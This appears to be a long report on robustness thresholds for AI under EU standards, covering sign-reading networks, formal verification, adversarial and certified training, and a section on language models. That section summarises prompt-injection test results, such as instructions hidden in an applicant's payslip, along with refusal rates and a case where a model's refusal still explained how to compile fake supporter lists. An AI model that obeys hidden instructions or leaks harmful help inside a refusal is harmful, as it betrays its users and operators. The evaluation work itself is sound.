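Many verification methods treat a network as a formula with exact numbers, but a computer rounds at every step. In the 16-bit format that many chips use, neighbouring numbers between 2 and 4 are about 0.002 apart. If the exact score for "30" is 3.0004 and the score for "80" is 3.0000, the car's chip stores both as 3. The scores are then tied in the car, even if a proof has correctly shown that "30" always scores higher in the formula.

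The order of the arithmetic steps can also change the result. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 and then subtracting 100,000,000 gives 0, while subtracting first gives 1. Two chips that order the steps differently can therefore give different answers for the same network and picture. The draft's check after a move to new hardware must account for such reordering where applicable.

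The competition's organisers faced the same problem. In earlier years they accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the limits on the input. One tool could then prove a requirement while another found a "counterexample" just outside the permitted range, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 the input must respect the limits exactly, and the organisers run the network on it in one fixed software environment. If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation without reaching it, the tool that submitted the counterexample keeps its points, but the result does not count against a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise, because borderline cases could still give different results on another system.

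Providers can make a proof carry over to the chip by proving a larger lead than they need. For changes of up to 1, the two-pixel network's lead is at least 1. If rounding on the car's chip can shift the lead by at most 0.1, the network still reads 30. A proven lead of 0.03 would not be enough. Providers can also verify the network in the exact form that runs on the chip, but this can be difficult, as the road-sign networks showed.

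The statistical check the draft recommends would catch an error that has become common, but it cannot replace the proof. Even a test on 30,000 independent signs without a mistake would support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000.

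## Thresholds for language models and agents

Suppose a bank uses a *language model*, a neural network that reads and writes text, to assess loan applications. This assistant reads the documents an applicant uploads, recommends a decision and writes a letter explaining it. If it can also act, for example by ordering a credit report, it is an *agent*. A tester can count mistakes in reading road signs because each sign has one correct reading. Thousands of differently worded letters could be acceptable, however, so a robustness requirement cannot demand that the text stay the same.

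A robustness threshold for a language model has to require that some property of the text stay the same. For example, a model's recommendation should not change when an applicant writes "I'm a nurse" instead of "I work in nursing", and no letter it writes should reveal another customer's data. Paul and Nandy point out that accuracy is well defined for a classifier, whereas a text generator has an unbounded range of outputs. The provider therefore has to choose which property to measure before setting a numerical threshold.

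The perturbation set is also undefined for language models. A limit of 8/255 on pixel changes defines a huge but exact set of images, whereas a user can write anything in any language. Testers therefore have to work from a sample of requests, which can be poor. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examined 160 requests that another research team had written to test whether models break AI companies' usage rules. Of the ten requests about political activities, it classified only one as a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven as borderline and two as clearly allowed. A model could therefore lose points for answering a legitimate question.

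Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same request can succeed once and fail the next time. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a test in which a coding agent received each of 61 malicious requests ten times. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time. It could be refusing every request about nine times in ten, or always refusing 55 of them and almost never refusing the other six. A user who kept retrying would eventually get help with all 61 requests in the first case, but with only six in the second.

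### One attempt or a hundred

The *attack success rate* is the share of attacks that a judge counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues note that in practice it is usually the share of the attacker's goals that are met, and that testers differ in how many attempts they allow for each goal. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

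**1 − (1 − p)ᵏ**

When p is 1%, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 63% over 100 attempts and 98% over 392. The number 392 comes from a published comparison of two attack methods. One scored 89% with 392 answers per request to choose from, and the other scored 31% with only one. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to judging one medical treatment by two-year survival and its competitor by three-year survival.

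To keep the risk over 100 independent attempts to 1%, a committee would have to set the limit for a single attempt at about 0.01%. Showing that a system meets that limit would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

However, real attempts are not independent. The table compares the formula with measurements of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an agent reads. For example, an applicant might hide a sentence in a payslip telling the bank's assistant to recommend approval. The figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat's report on Claude Opus 4.6 as an agent that operates a computer screen, and Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, which also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

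| Model | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

The formula overestimates the risk each time, probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose two assistants each perform 100 tasks, and a single attack attempt succeeds 1% of the time on average. If every task has the same 1% risk, an attacker with 100 attempts per task will succeed on about 63 tasks. If ten tasks have a 10% risk and the rest have none, the attacker will succeed on only those ten. A limit on the success rate of single attempts would not distinguish between these assistants, although the bank using the second one could solve its problem by giving the ten tasks back to its staff. A standard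 should therefore limit the share of tasks on which an attacker succeeds within a stated number of attempts.

The number of attempts depends on the attacker. Anthropic argues that repeated attempts make detection more likely, but also notes that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes. At a success rate of 0.1%, that would compromise one inbox on average. An honest-looking applicant may get only one attempt at the bank's assistant, while a fraud ring can try once under each name it has.

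### When the judge is wrong

Someone also has to decide whether each answer is a failure. People are slow and expensive, so testers often use another language model as the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its mistakes affect the result:

**measured rate = s × true rate + f × (1 − true rate)**

Here s is the share of real failures that the judge catches, and f is the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags. Suppose s is 90% and f is 2%. A system that fails 1% of the time would have a measured failure rate of 0.9% + 1.98% = 2.88%. Even a perfect system would have a measured rate of 2%, so no system could reliably pass a limit of 1%. If the judge instead raised no false alarms but missed half the failures, a system that fails 1.9% of the time would pass with a measured rate of 0.95%.

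*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reversing the formula:

**true rate = (measured rate − f) / (s − f)**

In the example, (2.88% − 2%) / (90% − 2%) gives the correct 1%. The tester estimates s and f from answers that people have also judged, and these estimates must be very precise when the limit is low. If the judge flagged four of 200 acceptable answers, f could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, and the corrected rate anywhere from zero to about 2.6%, so the tester could not tell whether the system meets a limit of 1%.

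Having people check every answer the judge flags may be cheaper. Out of 10,000 answers, this judge would flag about 288, of which 90 would be real failures. Checking the flagged answers would remove the false alarms but would not find the ten failures that the judge missed.

Comparisons between systems are harder still, because a judge can make different mistakes on each. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the answers from each. The measured attack success rate is nevertheless 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because the judge misses more successful attacks on the first and raises more false alarms on the second.

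Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data, though the judges were grading exam answers, not attacks. Fiedler measures a judge's quality as s − f, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large scored 0.09 on one model's answers and 0.38 on another's. Applying one set of error rates to both models' biology answers produced a confident result that wrongly ranked the better model as worse. Fiedler therefore recommends checking the judge separately on each model before trusting a corrected comparison, although this reduces the labour saved by using an automatic judge.

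The correction also divides by s − f, so it breaks down when the judge is close to guessing. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared automatic judges with human ratings of models under attack and found that the judges often performed near chance. Attacks can distort a model's answers, and a judge that works well on ordinary text may be less accurate on distorted answers. A standard that accepts automatic judges should at least require human checks on answers from the system being tested, under the same kinds of attack.

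This part is easier with agents, because a program can often check whether an agent took a forbidden action. Anthropic uses such a program in its browser tests. For the bank, a limit on wrongly changed recommendations would be easier to verify than one on misleading sentences in letters.

### What the tests of 2026 found

Two of Anthropic's tests give some idea of the effect of rewording. Mythos 5.1 responded harmlessly to 99.67% of harmful requests about elections when each was made in a single message. In longer conversations designed to wear down its safeguards, it responded appropriately 90% of the time, plus or minus five points. The tests use different cases and criteria, so rewording may not explain the whole difference.

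In one conversation, the user repeatedly reframed a request for a list of supporters with invented identities. The model kept refusing, but in its refusals it described how someone could compile such a list. This response would pass if the judge checked only for a refusal, but might fail if the judge checked for useful help.

The security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark of hidden-instruction attacks, which it built with model developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The attacks come from public competitions, and Gray Swan selected ones that worked against several models. In July, with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks, an attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of success against Opus 5. In September, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, that chance was 4.8%. Fable 5.1 was at 1.0%, the best model from another developer at 9.2%, and most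 of the others between 24% and 53%. Opus 5 would have passed a 3% limit in July and failed it in September. Its safeguards also differed between the two tests, so the new attacks may not account for all of the increase.

Because real attackers do not keep to a fixed list of attacks, Anthropic also tests coding agents with a Gray Swan program that learns to attack. Gray Swan trained it on 40 scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of those scenarios against the new models. Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded in September, with the models reasoning in writing before they act. The last column gives the share when *probes* also check the material an agent reads for hidden instructions.

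| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 was second best against the earlier attacker and worst against the stronger one. Anthropic considers the stronger attacker unrealistically well equipped, since it had practised on the test scenarios, but will use it as its main coding benchmark. A limit on the attack success rate therefore needs to specify the attacker, including how it was trained and what information it has about the system.

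The results also depend on what counts as the system. When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, a filter can pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Against the earlier attacker, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses. No attacks succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but this doesn't show how it would perform alone, because the filter decided which requests it received and may have left it the easier ones. A pass mark should apply to the filter and both models together, since that is what people use.

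Settings matter too. Gray Swan discovered that some earlier runs labelled "without thinking" had in fact used written reasoning, and Anthropic corrected the figures.

With its strongest safeguards on, Fable 5.1 withstood every attack in 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Anthropic developed those attacks against an older model, so the result is weaker evidence than a test with an attacker that adapts to Fable 5.1. A limit of zero successful attacks would be hard to defend in any case. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

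Resisting attacks from outsiders is also different from refusing malicious requests from users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test, yet refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models compared. The bank would need one limit for instructions hidden in payslips and another for employees who ask the assistant to do something illegal.

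### The bank's duties and the model maker's

Under the AI Act, two different companies could be responsible for these limits. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that the Commission's request for standards does not cover the duties on general-purpose AI models, but the standards should apply to every high-risk system, including one built around such a model. The bank's assistant would be high-risk because it assesses creditworthiness, so its provider would have to meet Article 15 even if another company had made the model.

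The Act covers model makers' duties in a separate chapter. Nolte and colleagues explain that Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, which broadly means the most capable ones. Their makers must evaluate them, including through documented adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. Article 55 sets no maximum attack success rate. Makers can show that they comply by using the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, which has them define their own criteria for acceptable risk.

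Some of those criteria contain numbers, but not for robustness. In the framework that Anthropic uses for the Code and similar rules, one threshold for harmful manipulation is a model's ability to run a deceptive influence campaign with less than 10% human oversight. This threshold limits what a model can do and doesn't cover how often a hidden instruction succeeds.

The assistant's provider cannot simply adopt the model maker's test results either, because it adds its own documents, tools and filters, and any of these can change the failure rate. Paul and Nandy give the example of an advisory chatbot whose rate of invented answers rises from 4% to 9% after its operator rebuilds the index of documents it consults. The operator sees no legal trigger for a new assessment because the model itself has not changed.

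The general management standards leave this problem to the provider. According to Paul and Nandy, ISO/IEC 42001 and the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST set out what an organisation should do without specifying the technical means. TS 104 008, a specification from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, comes closer because it covers continuous assessment through repeated audits. But it is not a harmonised standard, and it does not define which changes to a language model system should trigger a new test. The bank could set its own trigger, for instance by repeating its tests whenever it changes the model, the filters or the document index.

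## Whether a standard should fix the number

The bank with the loan assistant has to choose its own limits because no standard sets any. A committee could put a number in a *horizontal* standard, which covers AI systems in every industry, or in sector standards, such as one for medical devices and another for cars. It could also leave the number to providers but prescribe how they must choose and justify it.

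### What a fixed number needs

Davenport's requirement for a seat-belt clip applies however the force is divided between the belt's two straps. The tester puts the whole force on one strap, then on the other, then splits it equally between them. Davenport writes the amount as a placeholder, "NNN Newtons", because he is describing the form of an ideal requirement.

Three tests are used to represent every possible split of the load between the straps. This is reasonable because a clip that holds when either strap carries the whole load will almost certainly hold at 70/30. The same reasoning does not work for a neural network, since a sign reader could cope with light rain and heavy rain but misread a sign in moderate rain. The clip is also subject to only one kind of load, a pull, which engineers measure in one unit. Rain, glare and stickers have no common unit, so a committee would have to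 specify a separate level and a separate test for each.

A standard that fixes a number can still change, as the British seat-belt standard did. New editions came out in 1988 and 1991, and a UN regulation replaced it in 2002. But revisions every few years may be too slow for AI. Within two months, Claude Opus 5 would have gone from passing a 3% limit on hidden-instruction attacks to failing it.

Davenport also warns about "teaching to the test", which language examiners avoid by setting translations that candidates have not seen. His example is the diesel emissions scandal, in which carmakers in effect programmed cars to recognise the test. Volkswagen's software, for instance, ran the full emission controls in the laboratory but not on the road. The legal limit on emissions was clear, but carmakers could predict how it would be tested.

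A clip behaves the same way in a test as in a crash, so publishing its test does no harm. For a sign reader, a standard could publish the limit and the kinds of disturbance but keep the test pictures secret so that providers cannot train on them. Someone would have to collect new pictures regularly, and providers would no longer face exactly the same test. If two identical sign readers each misread 1% of signs on average, their results on different sets of 1,000 signs would typically differ by three or four misreadings. That difference is tolerable unless a product is close to the limit.

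### One number for every system

If a standard set one robustness threshold for AI systems in every sector, buyers could compare products directly, and no company could argue for a lower threshold for itself. But the same number can mean very different things for different tasks.

Davenport gives the example of a cancer that 1% of people have. One test always returns "no cancer". Another finds every case but raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy people. The first test is wrong 1% of the time and the second 1.98% of the time, so the useless test would pass an error limit of 1.5% and the useful one would fail. The useless test would also pass any limit on the performance drop, since its answer never changes.

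The Commission's request for standards defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task for which its developers designed it, so the committee has to know the task before it can choose a number. According to Davenport, standards groups are already writing lists of tasks and accuracy metrics for image recognition and language processing. But a single number for all image recognition would be too broad. The sign reader's 1% limit came from an assumed crash rate and the chance that a driver notices a mistake, and neither applies to a program that reads X-rays.

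A committee could instead set a universal minimum so low that every useful system passes. This would exclude very few products, and a harmonised standard would give the poor ones that passed a presumption of conformity. Numerical requirements for the evidence would apply better across different uses, such as the confidence level a tester must reach before declaring that a system has met its limit. A committee could set these for two or three levels of risk without knowing whether the system reads road signs or scores loan applications.

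The 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) also argues against universal figures, though it represents only the views of its seven authors. They think it may be impossible for standards to prescribe how to measure robustness for every AI system, or to list every technique for achieving it. They say standards should instead set criteria for choosing robustness measures and conditions for testing. For accuracy, they expect standards to help providers select both metrics and thresholds. Their entry on robustness covers metrics and test protocols but does not mention thresholds, much like the robustness clause in the Commission's request.

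### Letting providers justify their own

The best argument for letting the provider choose the number is that a limit derived from risk depends on how people will use the system and which safeguards surround it, and the provider usually knows most about both. The JRC authors attach two conditions. The standard must contain requirements, because a document that contains only guidance cannot give a presumption of conformity, and those requirements must be clear enough for someone to verify. The JRC authors consider a large number of abstract or open requirements "highly counterproductive".

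Tamponi and colleagues reply that the JRC brief's goal of standards general enough for every system and precise enough for each one is "a hardly feasible ambition". They expect it to lead to arbitrary choices and superficial compliance. They slightly overstate the brief's position, reporting that it allows sector-specific provisions only when "strictly necessary". The brief's wording is "when necessary", and it also allows requirements for particular types of system, such as computer vision.

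The objection about arbitrary choices is still a good one. The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 allows opposite verdicts on identical sign readers. Tamponi and colleagues also cite a checklist for assessing whether a standard meets the Commission's request and EU law. One criterion is that the standard's mandatory parts leave no room for arbitrary choices. A clause that only tells the provider to define a threshold would arguably fail that criterion.

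A required procedure can also lead assessors to check what a provider did instead of how well the system performed. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) translates the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor can carry out, including seven for robustness and safety. The assessor asks, for example, whether the provider has exposed the system to extreme loads and tested for attacks, and whether a human can take over after a failure. Only the check on the model's confidence scores directly compares those scores with the model's performance. None of the seven has a pass mark, so a sign reader that failed every stress test could still satisfy the check on stress testing.

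### Auditing the provider's reasons

In an October 2026 paper, Owotogbe and colleagues set out requirements for robustness audits. They call these meta-requirements because the requirements apply to audits of any AI system.

The team began with 2,890 records from three research databases and Google Scholar. Two researchers screened them independently, read 606 papers in full and kept the 74 that were relevant and of sufficient quality. The team then extracted passages about auditing, grouped those that raised the same concern and wrote 43 requirements. The database searches covered only papers that mentioned both practitioners and either interviews or surveys, so they may have missed purely technical work.

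They then invited 1,720 people found on GitHub and LinkedIn to rate the requirements, and received 128 usable responses. Respondents agreed with the requirements in 81% of the 5,504 ratings, and every requirement had at least 71% support. Two respondents pointed out that the list did not cover components from other companies. The researchers found support in the 74 papers for covering these components and added a 44th requirement, which nobody has rated. That requirement would matter to the bank, because its assistant depends on another company's language model.

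The survey is weak evidence that the requirements work. About four in five respondents had at most three years' experience of assessing robustness, and only a third had taken part in a robustness audit or assessment. It is also easy to agree that an auditor should check data for errors, and such agreement does not show that auditors who follow the list would stop a bad system. Owotogbe and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested the requirements in real audits.

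Two of the requirements seem to conflict over thresholds. One calls for the same acceptance rules whenever auditors assess similar claims, and the other calls for thresholds that fit the domain. Several respondents noticed this and asked for a balance between standardisation and flexibility. The requirements are compatible if claims count as similar only when they concern the same task in the same kind of use. Two systems that read German road signs would then have to meet the same threshold, while a credit-scoring system would have to meet a different one. On this reading, which goes further than the paper does, the requirements favour thresholds set for each sector over thresholds that each provider sets for itself.

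Good audits would still help if providers set their own thresholds. The list calls for an independent auditor with enough access, a statement of what the audit excludes, and conclusions no broader than the tests. A provider that set its limit at ten points because its prototype lost nine would have to defend that choice to someone with no stake in the product. But without a reference figure, the outcome would depend on how persuasive the auditor found the provider's reasons, and a second auditor might disagree.

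### Layers and a repository

Tamponi and colleagues propose combining horizontal and domain-specific standards. The horizontal standards would define terms, principles and general good practice. Each domain's standard would list possible disturbances, their causes and ways to reduce their effects. A repository would hold recommended tests, metrics, thresholds and benchmarks. The European standards bodies would maintain it, and providers could propose new methods and report how existing ones had worked for them.

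The domain standards are the strongest part of this proposal, because they would take the choice of disturbances away from the provider. A list for road-sign readers could include snow whether or not a particular product works in it. Tamponi and colleagues want these lists to be exhaustive, but that is too much to ask, and they themselves call it unrealistic to identify every risk.

The repository would be quicker to update than a standard but would have less legal force. New entries would be informative until the standards bodies adopted them, so following one would not give a provider a presumption of conformity. The repository could also recommend unsafe thresholds if it took them from common practice. For example, if most sign readers lose ten points in heavy rain, ten points could become the recommended limit. The repository would also have to be maintained, and Tamponi and colleagues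 note that a similar OECD catalogue is out of date.

### What the sector rules contain

In its concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) leaves robustness thresholds to the company applying for approval, even though aviation has strict safety targets. The applicant must define robustness and stability metrics and set acceptable levels for each. It must also verify that the model is stable throughout its domain of use, and test it in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs outside that domain, and on adversarial examples.

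The level the applicant chooses has to fit the safety assessment of the whole system. EASA outlines a calculation similar to the one for the sign reader. The applicant lists the ways the AI component can fail, sets provisional thresholds and converts the measured performance into a probability for each failure. The applicant then accounts for the software that processes the model's output and for regions of the domain where errors are more common.

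The applicant also has to add a margin in case the model does worse in service than in development. One formula that EASA gives for this margin is

**√[(d × ln(2N/d) + ln(1/δ)) / N]**

N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex the type of model is, and δ is the accepted chance that the true gap is larger. For a fairly simple model with d = 1,000, a million examples and δ = 5%, the margin is 8.7 percentage points, which would be useless for a sign reader with an error limit of 1%. EASA acknowledges that such margins are often too large for neural networks and suggests using a large separate test set instead. It also says that linking probabilities from machine learning to safety analysis needs further study.

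A second aviation document, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), is a draft guideline from the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE. It has developers set performance requirements at the system level and restricts where they can use machine learning. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Developers cannot use the guideline for components graded A or B, or for models that keep learning after release. These restrictions limit the harm a model can do without requiring agreement on how to measure its robustness. The two bodies had planned to publish the guideline in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December.

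EASA is also writing rules in response to the AI Act. On 10 November 2025, it opened a consultation on its proposed specifications for trustworthy AI, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply this general framework to particular areas of aviation. This resembles the layers that Tamponi and colleagues propose, but within a single industry. In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA still describes robustness testing as evidence about a "declared operational domain" with a clear link to the safety assessment, so the emphasis remains on justification.

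Road vehicle rules do contain a real number. UN Regulation 157 covers cars that steer and brake for themselves within a motorway lane. In its original version, adopted in 2020, the car must avoid hitting a slower vehicle that cuts in if the time left before a collision is more than

**v / 12 + 0.35 seconds**

where v is the difference in speed in metres per second. At a difference of 36 km/h, or 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. The rule applies only if the other vehicle keeps a steady speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Like the seat-belt requirement, it describes an exact load and an outcome that anyone can observe. It limits the whole car, whose camera software may miss the other vehicle in several frames as long as the car brakes in time.

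Other rules are closer to aviation's approach. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun dazzling a camera, and the manufacturer sets the criteria for acceptable risk. ISO/PAS 8800 extends vehicle safety requirements to AI components, also without setting a general threshold. The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires devices to perform as their manufacturers intended and their risks to be acceptable given the benefits, but sets no error rate for AI. IEEE 3129, a standard for image recognition services, specifies tests and indicators for corrupted and attacked images, but its published summary does not mention a pass mark.

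| Rule | Who sets the performance limit | What the limit applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's concept paper | Applicant, from the safety assessment | AI component |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 (draft) | Developer, with use restricted to level C and below | Whole system, then AI component |
| UN Regulation 157 | The regulation | Whole car |
| ISO 21448 | Manufacturer | Whole driving function |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Manufacturer | AI component |
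| EU Medical Device Regulation | Manufacturer | Whole device |
| IEEE 3129 | No limit in its summary | Neither |

The fixed performance figure in the table applies to a whole product in a precisely described situation. Vehicle rules could likewise limit how often a car drives dangerously fast after misreading a sign in a stated amount of rain. Each carmaker would then work out how many signs its sign reader may misread, and a carmaker with a better digital map could use a weaker reader. But a company selling the same reader to several carmakers would have to meet a different limit for each.

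## Methods that make a system more robust

A carmaker whose sign-reading network fails its test in the rain can change the network or the system around it, for example by adding a second source for the speed limit. Most changes to the network help against only one kind of disturbance, some provably. Changes around the network can also catch failures nobody foresaw, provided the system detects the problem or the second source does not fail at the same time.

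### Training on disturbed data

*Data augmentation* is the simplest method. During training, a program alters copies of the images, such as by adding artificial rain of random strength, and keeps the original labels. This takes little extra computing, but someone has to check that the labels are still correct. For example, mirroring is safe for a photo of a cat but turns a "turn left" sign into a "turn right" sign.

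The method also works for text. AESIA (2025), the Spanish agency that supervises AI, recommends it for language systems in its guide to robustness. One example is software that detects false reports to the police. To test it, the provider makes variants of real reports by randomly changing 5% of the words. A provider could also train on these variants, but a random change can delete a "not" and turn a true report into a false one.

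Networks usually improve on the disturbances they trained on, as Shen and colleagues found with the corruptions they used. It is less clear whether this training helps under conditions that software did not simulate. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 networks under 213 conditions. Some conditions were artificial, such as noise and simulated weather, while others used unmodified photographs collected differently from the training pictures.

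A network that is better on ordinary pictures is usually better on unfamiliar ones too, so the researchers first worked out how much of any improvement this explained. They plotted the two accuracies of 78 ordinary networks, which fell close to a line, and defined

**effective robustness = accuracy on the new pictures − accuracy the line predicts**

On this measure, robustness to artificial changes often carried over little or not at all to natural ones. Most of the 86 networks with a special robustness method did no better on the new photographs than their ordinary accuracy predicted. The main exception was training on larger and more varied collections of real pictures. One network trained on a billion Instagram photographs scored 1.5 percentage points above its predicted accuracy, and another trained on 11,000 categories of object scored 2.1 points above. But a network trained on 300 million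 pictures from a Google collection scored 0.2 points below, so a large number of pictures is not enough on its own.

*Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) found that some selections of artificial corruptions predict natural robustness much better than others, so the choice of corruptions may explain part of the earlier study's disappointing result. Both studies are old and concern photographs of everyday objects, and networks trained on far larger collections may behave differently. A provider can check whether training on artificial rain helps its own product in real rain by testing the trained system on a reserved set of photographs taken in real rain.

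### Adversarial training

Augmentation lowers the average error over random disturbances. *Adversarial training* instead searches for the worst permitted change to each training picture and trains the network on the result. The objective is

**min over θ of { mean over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ] }**

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for a training picture and y for its label. δ is a change to the picture that belongs to the permitted set S, and L is the loss, which is large when the network is wrong. The attacker chooses δ to make the loss as large as possible, and the developer chooses θ to make that largest loss small.

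A model with two inputs shows one training step. Its lead, the score for "30" minus the score for "80", is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 5, and a picture of a 30 sign has x₁ = 1, a strong clue, and x₂ = 0.1, a faint one. The developer wants a lead of at least 1 and counts any shortfall as the loss. On the unaltered picture the lead is 1.5 and the loss is zero, so ordinary training would change nothing. With attacks of up to 0.2 on each input, the step goes as follows:

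1. **Attack.** Both weights are positive, so the attacker lowers both inputs, to 0.8 and −0.1.
2. **Loss.** The lead falls to 1 × 0.8 + 5 × (−0.1) = 0.3, a shortfall of 0.7.
3. **Update.** The program moves the weights in the direction that reduces this loss. With a step size of 1, it adds the altered inputs to the weights, which gives w₁ = 1.8 and w₂ = 4.9.

The worst-case lead is now 1.8 × 0.8 − 4.9 × 0.1 = 0.95. The model relies more on the clue that an attacker cannot easily reverse.

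Nobody can calculate the worst change directly for a real network, so Bartoldson and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent. They start from a random change and take ten steps of 2/255, keeping the total change within the usual limit of 8/255. For example, the random start might move a pixel value from 100 to 103, and the steps might then take it to 105, 107 and finally 108, where it stops. With these extra calculations, a training step takes about nine times as much computation as usual.

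The method also needs a lot of data. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, and Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million artificial ones from an image generator. Better artificial images gave better results, so this approach helps only where a good generator exists for the task.

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) report in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* that accuracy under the usual CIFAR-10 attack rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. They found that extra computing power helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training, and that some of the leading results were hard to reproduce exactly. Progress has since slowed, and the most robust network in Bunzel's July 2026 comparison reaches 75.28%. Robust networks are usually less accurate on ordinary pictures. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the 30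 robust networks in Bunzel's comparison were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same design.

Training for too long can make a network less robust. It learns to resist attacks on the training pictures specifically, while its accuracy on attacked test pictures falls. Developers can measure accuracy on attacked pictures from a separate set and stop training when it begins to drop. Training on new artificial pictures also helps, because the network has less opportunity to memorise any one of them.

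Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and sometimes makes a system less robust to other kinds, as the comparison of 32 attacks showed. It can help or hurt with natural changes. Taori and colleagues took video clips in which neighbouring frames look almost identical to people, and scored each network on its worst frame in each clip. Adversarially trained networks lost less accuracy between frames than the line predicted, by 6.7 points on one set of clips and 4.9 on the other. But on their worst frames, they were on average 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than networks of the same design without adversarial training. A limit on the performance drop would therefore have favoured the less accurate networks.

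New attacks keep appearing after training. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review combined with a testing tool, cites an attack method that raised the success rate against a defended language model from 2% to 50%. It also describes research arguing that defences should adapt to new attack types as they emerge, which would require providers to pay for adversarial training more than once.

### Training for a proof

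Adversarial training may underestimate the worst-case loss because its search can miss the input change that causes it. *Certified training* instead calculates an upper bound on that loss at each training step, usually with interval bounds, and adjusts the weights to reduce the bound.

The two-pixel network used earlier to explain proofs shows how adversarial and certified training differ. With changes of up to 1 per pixel, its lowest possible lead is 3. An attack that gets stuck at the unaltered picture measures a lead of 7, while interval bounds give −1. Adversarial training with that attack would have no errors to correct. Certified training would keep changing the weights until the bound was positive, even though the network makes no mistakes under these changes. This makes the network easier to verify, but it restricts the weights more than robustness requires and lowers accuracy.

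Developers soften this in several ways. They often begin with ordinary training and widen the intervals gradually. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, compare methods that also mix in attacks. One of them, MTL-IBP, uses a weighted average of the two losses:

**loss = α × upper bound + (1 − α) × loss under attack**

A higher α favours proofs over ordinary accuracy. SABR, another method, calculates intervals for only a small box around the worst change that an attack has found. Because the box does not cover every permitted change, the calculation does not prove robustness, and a verification program has to check the finished network.

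Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tried 300 settings of each method on each task. For changes of up to 2/255 on CIFAR-10, tuning improved SABR by more than one percentage point in both ordinary and proved accuracy. At 8/255, older methods were still competitive, and they conclude that progress at larger sizes has stalled. Even the winner of the 2026 verification competition could prove only slightly more than a third of images robust at that size.

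Published scores in this field are also somewhat too high because many researchers choose settings on the images they use for the final test. When Kaulen et al. chose the settings on separate images, every set of results was worse. Checking the final networks took 1,311 hours for MTL-IBP and 1,585 for SABR at 2/255. Cutting the time limit per image from 1,000 seconds to 100 reduced this to 208 and 227 hours without changing which settings were best.

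Another approach is to limit how strongly the network can amplify any change. If each of ten layers can at most double a change, the whole network might amplify it 1,024 times. If no layer can enlarge it, neither can the network. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, explain how this gives a certified radius from a single run. For changes measured by the Euclidean norm,

**certified radius = lead over the runner-up / (L × √2)**

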